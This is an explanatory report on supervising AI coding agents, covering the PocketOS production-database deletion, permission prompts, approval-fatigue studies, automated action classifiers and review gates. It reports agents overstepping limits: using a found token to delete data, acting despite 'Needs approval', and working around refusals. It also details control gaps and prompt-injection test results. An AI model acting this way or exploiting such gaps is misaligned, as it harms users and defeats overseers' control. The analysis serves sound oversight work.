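PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026 even though it had a separate environment for testing. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day or two later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume holding the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

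Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data. He blames Railway, whose tokens he describes as all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers can limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up steps didn't make this option obvious. But a token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's data, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for such tokens only restrict which projects or environments they can reach. He mentions finer permissions only for apps that connect on a user's behalf.

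At first the loss looked permanent, because Railway's backups had disappeared along with the volume and the newest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says all of the data was restored. He explains that Railway keeps further backups at another site for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane couldn't get at them that weekend.

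PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it on request after the event. It does suggest that the rules, unlike Yue's instruction, were still in the text the model was working from. One rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the usual version-control program, but deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. A person would have understood the rule's purpose, but no system enforced either its wording or its purpose.

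PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token off the machine. A sandbox would have helped if it had blocked access to the file containing the token or to Railway. Railway could have made the deletion reversible. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent by a program, like the agent's, took effect at once. A week later, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that those requests would get the same 48 hours. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with this delay he could have undone the deletion and avoided the disruption to his weekend.

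The new delay covers the mistake this agent made, but another agent may make a different one, such as overwriting the bookings without deleting the volume. A daily backup with another provider would protect PocketOS in both cases. It would have cut the loss to a day of bookings, and Crane could have set it up without waiting for Railway.

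## Asking a person to approve each action

Even with limited account permissions and good backups, an agent still needs to take some actions that are hard to undo, such as correcting thousands of customer records. The most direct control over these actions is a permission prompt. It protects the company only if the person reads it and a refusal stops the action, and neither is certain.

### From request to answer

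Claude Code still has a Manual mode, in which the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic, users can switch to it at any time, although new sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode.

Suppose the invoicing company's agent has edited some code and its next step is to run the tests. The model outputs a request to run "npm test", a common command for starting a project's tests. The harness compares the request with any saved rules, which can forbid it, allow it or require a prompt. If no rule covers it, the harness pauses the agent and displays the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a question about whether to proceed. The documentation from Anthropic gives the possible answers and their effects:

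| Answer | This command | Later commands |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs | The next request brings a new prompt |
| Yes, and don't ask again for "npm test" commands | Runs | Commands that begin with "npm test" run in this project without a prompt |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs | A second AI model checks actions in place of the user |
| No | Doesn't run, and the agent stops | The next request brings a new prompt |
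| No, with a comment | Doesn't run, and the agent continues with the comment as the reason | The next request brings a new prompt |

A user can also attach a comment to "Yes", but the agent receives it only after the command has run, which is too late for a condition such as "but only on the test copy". To set a condition, the user has to answer "No" and put it in the comment.

When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "Don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every later session in that repository. Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. The saved rule matches only the command's text. For example, "npm test" runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, so an agent that edits the script changes what the approved command does. Anthropic warns of a similar gap with programs that launch other programs, because a rule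 allowing the launcher also allows a deletion command run through it.

Many users have gone further and written very broad rules by hand. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had hand-written rules for commands. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice amounts to the same thing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python".

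An agent may also interpret a refusal more narrowly than the user intended. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. One had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often look for another way after a refusal, which is useful if the person objected only to the method but harmful if they objected to the outcome. Someone who doesn't want old invoices deleted should therefore refuse with a comment such as "don't delete invoices by any method", and check that the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete them.

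### What the prompt has to show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the paper examined only reports of harm, they can't show how often prompts fail, but they do show what was missing when prompts failed.

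The invoicing company's agent could present its mistaken date correction in the same way, as a request to run a script called "fix_dates.py". A developer can't judge that request without opening the script and looking at the database. To make a real decision, the developer needs to see the target, its current state, the exact change, the reason, and whether anyone can undo it. The figures in this example are invented:

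| Element | What the prompt shows | What the developer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Stored invoices in the production database | This isn't the test copy |
| Current state | Of 5,300 invoices, 46 have a due date before their issue date, all from one customer | The other customers' dates look fine |
| Exact change | Swap day and month on all 5,300, so that 7 March becomes 3 July | The change would damage correct invoices |
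| Reason | A customer reported swapped dates | Only one customer complained |
| Undo | Last backup at 2 a.m., about an hour to restore | Invoices created since 2 a.m. would be lost |

The agent can give the reason for an action, but the harness should take the rest of the approval request from the systems themselves. An agent that wrongly believes every date is swapped will describe its change as a repair. This is also why Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the model that checks actions in auto mode.

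*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes explanations, which give reasons why an output might be right, from practical ways to find out that it is wrong. One such way is a dry run, in which a command reports what it would change without changing anything. In Jarmak's system, commands that change things do a dry run by default, and someone has to add an explicit instruction to apply the changes. The approval prompt can then show the exact change that the dry run reported.

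Somebody has to build this display separately for each tool, which is reasonable for the production database but not for every command the agent might run. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, and that irreversible actions get a stronger warning or an extra confirmation.

The extra confirmation should require the person to look at something. Jarmak suggests asking for a specific piece of evidence, because anyone can tick a box that asks "Have you reviewed this?" For the date correction, the prompt could require the developer to type the number of customers whose dates are wrong. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 participants by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which steps that forced people to think first reduced their acceptance of wrong AI answers, while explanations didn't. The most effective steps were also the least popular, so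 a company should use them for only a few actions.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These high rates are weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions (Trębacz and colleagues), 720 would have interrupted the user, and an automated reviewer refused only 7 of those. If that reviewer was roughly right, a person who read every request carefully would still have approved about 99% of them.

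The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them. A plan is easier to judge than the fortieth command in a series because it describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language and arrives once. But the two rejection rates measure different things. Users who reject a plan can stay in planning mode and say what they want changed, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision, unrelated to danger. The contrast suggests that people engage when they understand the question and saying no is useful to them.

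After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Also, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably too low because people may not notice or admit the change. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

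The survey also suggests that people focus on requests that look risky. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it can miss dangerous requests that look routine, such as one to run a harmful script with an ordinary name. Respondents came from professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

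Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the others (67%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the gap remained. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

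Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely, so the survey doesn't establish that adding a diff to a prompt would make careless people more careful. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously quickly.

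### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic tested directly whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the automated check on the same commands.

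The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. From the published totals it is possible to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have caught six more dangerous commands than the 937 the check caught alone. Willison notes that the check would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the table shows that the testers missed nearly all of those too.

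Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

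The 13.6% rate may not apply to ordinary users. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and published it while making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Developers looking at their company's customer records would probably read more closely, though real work brings deadlines and familiarity, which make people read less. The published figures also leave out how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands.

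Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would catch only about 41% of clearly dangerous commands, and presumably fewer of the subtle ones. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes production changes makes sense only if reviewers are much more careful than the testers were.

### When an approval has a real effect

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to set out when a person can oversee a system effectively. The person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own decisions, and the intention to do the job. This is a conceptual argument that no experiment has yet confirmed, but it translates readily into requirements for a permission prompt. The person needs information, time and the authority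 to refuse, and the action has to wait for their answer.

The information a reviewer has depends on what the prompt contains, and the time they have to consider it depends on their workday. One of Salerno's interviewees often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made errors from trusting an automated system more severe, but not more frequent. A company can reduce the pressure by letting the agent work on something else while it waits, so that a ten-minute check doesn't hold up all its work.

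A person may have a "No" button without real authority to refuse. A junior employee who has to justify every refusal to the founder, but never an approval, will find it easier to approve. The developer who set the task usually also approves the agent's steps, which is a conflict of interest because they want the task done. For the few tools at the top of the ranking, a colleague with no stake in the deadline should decide.

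The action also has to wait for approval, and some products don't guarantee this. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to withdraw the tool. A draft does little harm, but users couldn't tell from the setting which actions would wait.

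Approval systems that a team builds for itself can fail too. Jarmak audited an approval queue they had designed to reserve certain decisions for people, and found that missing components let scripts bypass it. The software also didn't properly check that the command it ran was the one the person had reviewed. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases like these, in which a person only seems to influence the system. One of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work.

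### Testing the gate

A team should first test whether the gate holds, and it needs no inattentive colleagues for that. It should work in a test environment, because a gate that fails there changes nothing that matters. Based on Jarmak's advice, the useful checks are:

- Refuse a request, then confirm that the action didn't happen by any other route.
- Leave a request unanswered, and confirm that it expires without running.
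- Approve a request, change the command before it runs, and confirm that a new prompt appears.
- Switch off a program that the gate depends on, and confirm that the action stays blocked.

The team can then test its own staff's attention with planted requests, as in the 1,053-tester experiment. The harness asks the person to approve a dangerous action that the agent never proposed, and nothing runs whether they approve or refuse. The agent doesn't see the request, so its work isn't affected. The planted requests should look like the agent's usual ones. Some should contain obvious errors and others subtle ones, such as a familiar clean-up command aimed at the production database instead of the test copy. Some should come at the end of a long session, when people are likely to be least attentive.

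The company should tell its staff that planted requests will appear, without saying when, and tell each person the result straight after they answer. It should look only at the whole team's result, because people who fear a bad personal score will start refusing harmless requests to improve it, which makes the work worse. Staff who expect tests will probably also read more carefully, so the measured rate may be higher than the rate would be without tests. If the company plants too many, though, people may come to assume that every alarming prompt is a test and read less carefully.

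Suppose the team catches 17 of 20 planted requests, or 85%. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from about 64% to 95%, so the team can't tell whether it misses one dangerous request in twenty or one in three. Catching 170 of 200 would narrow the range to between 79% and 89%, but a ten-person company would need to plant requests for a year or more to reach 200.

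A sample of 20 is enough to detect a gate that catches few bad actions. If the team caught only 3 of 20, close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the range for its catch rate would be about 5% to 36%, far below that of the team that caught 17. The team can also use its measured catch rate in place of the guessed d in the cost rule. With d at 13.6%, the $40 review of the production migration still pays for itself, but it reduces the $1,000 expected loss by only $136.

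A review can therefore be worth doing and still be far too weak to rely on. A team with such a result should cut the number of other prompts and improve the information this one shows, then plant another 20 requests. If reviewers still catch few of them, the agent shouldn't have the tool, even if someone is willing to approve each use.

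## Supervising without a prompt for every action

A company that keeps permission prompts for a few dangerous actions still has to control all the others. It can write standing rules that allow or block certain kinds of action in advance, use an automated permission check such as Claude Code's auto mode, or have someone watch the agent and interrupt it. All three methods reduce the number of prompts, but they also let through some actions that a person reading each prompt carefully would have stopped.

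### What people did with their own rules

In August 2026 Yan tested whether people who write standing rules are better protected against overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, most of them about email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

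One group answered a prompt for every action. For another group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting 8 run and passing the other 10 to the participant. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model review, then prompts | Own rules |
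|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, with any set-up | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their few "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and the participants approved 133 of them. After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, the gap between this group and the people who answered every prompt was still statistically reliable, but the gap to the model-review group was not.

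Some of the difference in approvals comes from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so only the more permissive participants answered those. That can't explain the difference on spending, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Those participants approved the lounge pass 61% of the time, against 32% among people who answered a prompt for everything. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already done the careful part. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, then set "ask" for that category and later got a prompt about the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

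Nothing in the day's goals required reading private information, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never" and kept their other choices the same, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 39.6%. They couldn't have known that in advance, and keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable.

The model review was more accurate than its row in the table suggests. It flagged all seven overreach actions for the participants to review, and they approved them 46% of the time. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven required actions. Yan generated the model's decisions once, before the study, so these figures describe one run on 18 actions, not a general error rate.

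The participants had no money or data at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rules group in a second round, after the random assignment had ended. The first round alone gave a similar result, though with only 16 people in the rules group. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a team can't judge how well protected it is by how in control its members feel.

### Why these people refused more than the paid testers

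People who answered every prompt in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, even though the actions in Yan's study were milder.

The wording probably mattered, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, the amount or the data involved. Anyone can compare "buy a $25 lounge pass" with the goals of the day, but a command is much harder to judge. Bad actions were also much more common in Yan's study, where seven of the 18 actions were overreach, while the testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. People keep checking when they find something to refuse at every second or third prompt.

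Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, while the testers had coding tasks to finish.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. A company can copy some of the helpful conditions for the prompts it keeps. It should still expect mistakes, because Yan's participants had all of these conditions and approved about 40% of the overreach.

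### Rules that settle something

Three of Yan's four broad categories contained both wanted and unwanted actions. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. People can decide on a narrower rule in advance because they can picture everything it covers. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI similarly recommends allowing a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than everything that begins with "python".

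OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company sets network rules for its own staff. Codex can connect to destinations that the company expects, can't connect to those it has ruled out, and has to ask about unfamiliar ones. In this scheme "ask" covers only what nobody has yet thought about. For the invoicing company, a set of rules on the same pattern might look like this:

| Kind of action | Rule | Reason |
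|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests in the sandbox | Allow | Any damage stays in the sandbox |
| Read logs from the staging environment | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Install a package the project doesn't use yet | Ask | It is rare, and the answer depends on the task |
| Connect to an unfamiliar server | Ask | It is rare, and data could leave this way |
| Open files that hold passwords | Never | No task needs them |
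| Change the agent's own permission settings | Never | It would undo the other rules |

If an "ask" rule produces many prompts a day, someone should split it into narrower ones. Yan suggests that the software could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company can therefore use repeated approvals only to choose which rules to review. Before changing "ask" to "allow", someone then checks what the approved actions did, at a time when they aren't busy.

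Old rules also need pruning. When a user switches Claude Code into auto mode, the program suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because commands allowed by that rule would skip the automated check. The rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. A developer who returns to Manual mode to be careful may therefore have less protection than in auto mode if an old rule still allows every Python command.

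### How an automated check works

Auto mode is now the default mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other apps on several plans, which brings it to many people who don't write software.

Anthropic described the design for Claude Code in March 2026. Some actions run at once because they use tools on a fixed safe list, such as those for reading and searching files, or because one of the user's narrow rules allows them. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, since people can review and reverse them through version control. All other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that sorts them into allowed and blocked.

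The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model reconsiders the action, reasoning at length, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the quick stage, so the slow one adds little time or computation.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it directly. But if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had added some facts about the environment to the classifier's input, such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

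Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, and the agent requests the deletion of several branches on the shared server. Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent has chosen for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the check should block the request. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This limit matters because the check could make a mistake on each new attempt.

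Auto mode blocks some actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending passwords or private code outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Michael and Roesner studied five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated review that gave them little transparency or control. Claude Code addresses part of this criticism by letting users read the default rules and add their own, but they still can't predict how the model will apply a rule to a particular action.

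### How often the check is wrong

In March, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as the full check.

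In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic wrote that the check is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. By Anthropic's count in August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But it called the check "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

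In the same post, Anthropic reported on a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check after seeing some of them, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On these, the strengthened check caught about half of what it had missed before and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. The 7% doesn't replace the check's 17% miss rate, because a planted attack differs from an agent that goes too far in trying to help.

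Anthropic also used its severity scale to compare manual approval with auto mode in flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting production data, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison supports the check more directly than any test because it covers real work. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode share would look smaller even with no real difference in harm. Anthropic sells the product and ran the analysis, and no outsider has repeated it.

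Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test for it, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The check in Codex made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%, and OpenAI had released a newer version of it by the time Anthropic published the figures.

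### Ten thousand actions

Suppose the agents in a company take 10,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous. The 20 is invented, but the rates for the automated check come from the March results. The last two rows assume that a person sees a prompt for every dangerous action.

| Control | Dangerous actions that run | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Quick first stage only | 1 | 848 |
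| Full automated check | 3 | 40 |
| A person as attentive as the paid testers | 17 | Not measured |
| A person who catches 85% | 3 | Not measured |

The full check blocks about 57 actions, of which 17 are dangerous. About seven in ten of its refusals are false alarms, but these do little harm because the agent usually finds another way without interrupting anyone. To do as well as the check, a person would have to consistently catch more than four in five dangerous actions. Given the uncertainty in the 17% figure, between 2 and 6 dangerous actions could run.

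Finding those few afterwards is hard. Someone who read a random 200 of the roughly 9,940 actions that ran would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of the three. A team learns more by sending the check dangerous requests in a test environment and counting how many it allows.

The cost of the errors an automated check misses depends on what the agent can reach. If the agent can access only its own branch and a sandbox, three missed errors at $50 each cost $150. If one of them is a bad production migration, that error alone costs $200,000. An automated check is therefore a good replacement for the many prompts about moderate risks, but it doesn't justify widening the agent's access.

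### Harder tests and other designs

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode from outside the company. They wrote 128 requests that were clear in purpose but often vague about the target, such as cancelling "my stale job" in a queue that also held other jobs with similar names. In April 2026, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 of those (81.0%) ran. The check also blocked 19.8% of the authorised actions.

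Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which the design lets through unchecked. The classifier examined 91 of the unauthorised actions and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. The check only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out. Their tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far. The test used simulated systems and one model, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Still, the results suggest that the miss rate rises steeply when staff give agents loosely worded jobs on shared systems. More explicit wording didn't clearly reduce the misses. Only the person who wrote the request knows which job they meant, so in these cases asking them is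 more useful than relying on the classifier.

The unchecked file edits are easier to deal with. Anthropic allows them because version control makes them reversible, but that reason doesn't hold if a file in the project controls a live system. The invoicing company should keep such files outside the agent's project folder.

A check that receives only the text of a command has the same weakness as a prompt that shows only the text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what the command changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Of 682 tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7% ended in harm under this check, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but it used another company's model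 as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The researchers were testing their own system, and each system attempted each task once. The method can't test an email or a payment inside the copy, because the effects would reach outside it, so the researchers switched off outbound network access.

In Codex, most actions run inside the sandbox, and the check covers only requests to go beyond it. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample of 10,000 actions, the check refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of 3, which fits their estimate that with the check, sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

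Trębacz and colleagues also tested the check on artificial cases, where it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of the most serious kinds. They warn that the check isn't guaranteed to work, since their own testers misled it, and that it wouldn't protect against a model deliberately hiding its intentions. They add that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. A company using Codex therefore has to decide carefully what goes into the sandbox, just as a company using Claude Code has to decide what goes into the project folder.

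### Watching and interrupting

Many users have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic published these figures a month before it described auto mode, so probably no second model was checking the actions in most of those sessions.

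A change of strategy is one plausible reason, but there are others. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also required approvals by default at the time, so part of the shift may only reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves.

People mostly interrupt an agent to steer its work, which suggests that this kind of oversight is good for steering. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was adding missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had got enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though some corrections may have stopped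 one. The 9% figure therefore doesn't measure how much harm interruptions prevent.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). These questions help with the ambiguous requests that automated checks handle badly. But the agent stops only if the model generates a question, which it doesn't do when it is confidently wrong. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

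Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks get more complex. In Anthropic's wider sample of tool calls, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes from this study that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the aim should be to ensure people can intervene when it matters. The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first claim. Supporting the second takes more than a count of interruptions, because the figures don't show whether people intervened in time.

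### When watching comes too late

An interruption comes in time only if a person can notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before it does much damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. Half of the turns in Anthropic's data lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for someone who has looked away. The longest lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long.

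Suppose the invoicing company's agent is rewriting the dates on 5,300 invoices at 20 a second, which takes under four and a half minutes. A developer who glances at the screen every ten minutes will usually see a mistake only after the job is done, and will then need the backup. If the harness instead changes 50 invoices and waits fifteen minutes before continuing, the developer has time to notice the error and stop the job with only those 50 affected. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a smaller version of this pause, a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

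A pause like this helps only if someone is there to respond. If the developer is at lunch, the agent continues after the fifteen minutes. For an action that the company can't undo, the harness should wait for an answer however long it takes.

Watching is enough when the agent works on its own branch or in a sandbox, because interrupting late wastes some work but does little other harm. It is also enough for slow jobs whose mistakes show up early and are easy to repair. Anthropic notes that watching suits software better than most fields because people can run a program and see whether it works. A contract or a medical summary can look right to a supervisor who lacks the expertise to write one, and that supervisor will see no reason to interrupt.

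## Reviewing a change before it is merged

A software company can check an agent's finished code before anyone relies on it, so it doesn't have to watch the agent write it. The agent edits freely on its own branch, and the company decides once, at the merge, whether to accept the result. This kind of checkpoint is called a review gate, and work can't pass it without a stated check or approval.

### From branch to deployment

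The agent commits its work to its own branch and opens a pull request. Automated tests run on the proposed change, a person reviews the diff, someone merges the change, and the company deploys it.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the branch | Nothing, but errors stay away from colleagues | Anything the agent does outside the repository |
| Pull request | Edits to files that have nothing to do with the task | The commands the agent ran and the files it only read |
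| Automated tests | Broken behaviour that someone has written a test for | Behaviour that no test covers, and a misunderstood request |
| A person's review | A wrong fix, a needless change, a weakened test | Whatever the reviewer doesn't know or is too tired to notice |
| Merge | Clashes with a colleague's edits to the same lines | Two changes that combine cleanly as text but not in use |
| Deployment | Faults that appear only with real data | Harm to customers before anyone notices |

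The company can catch more problems at the last stage by deploying to the staging environment first. For a change to invoices, a developer can produce last month's invoices with both the old and new versions and compare them. If the change should affect one customer but everyone's invoices differ, the developer can see the mistake before it reaches customers.

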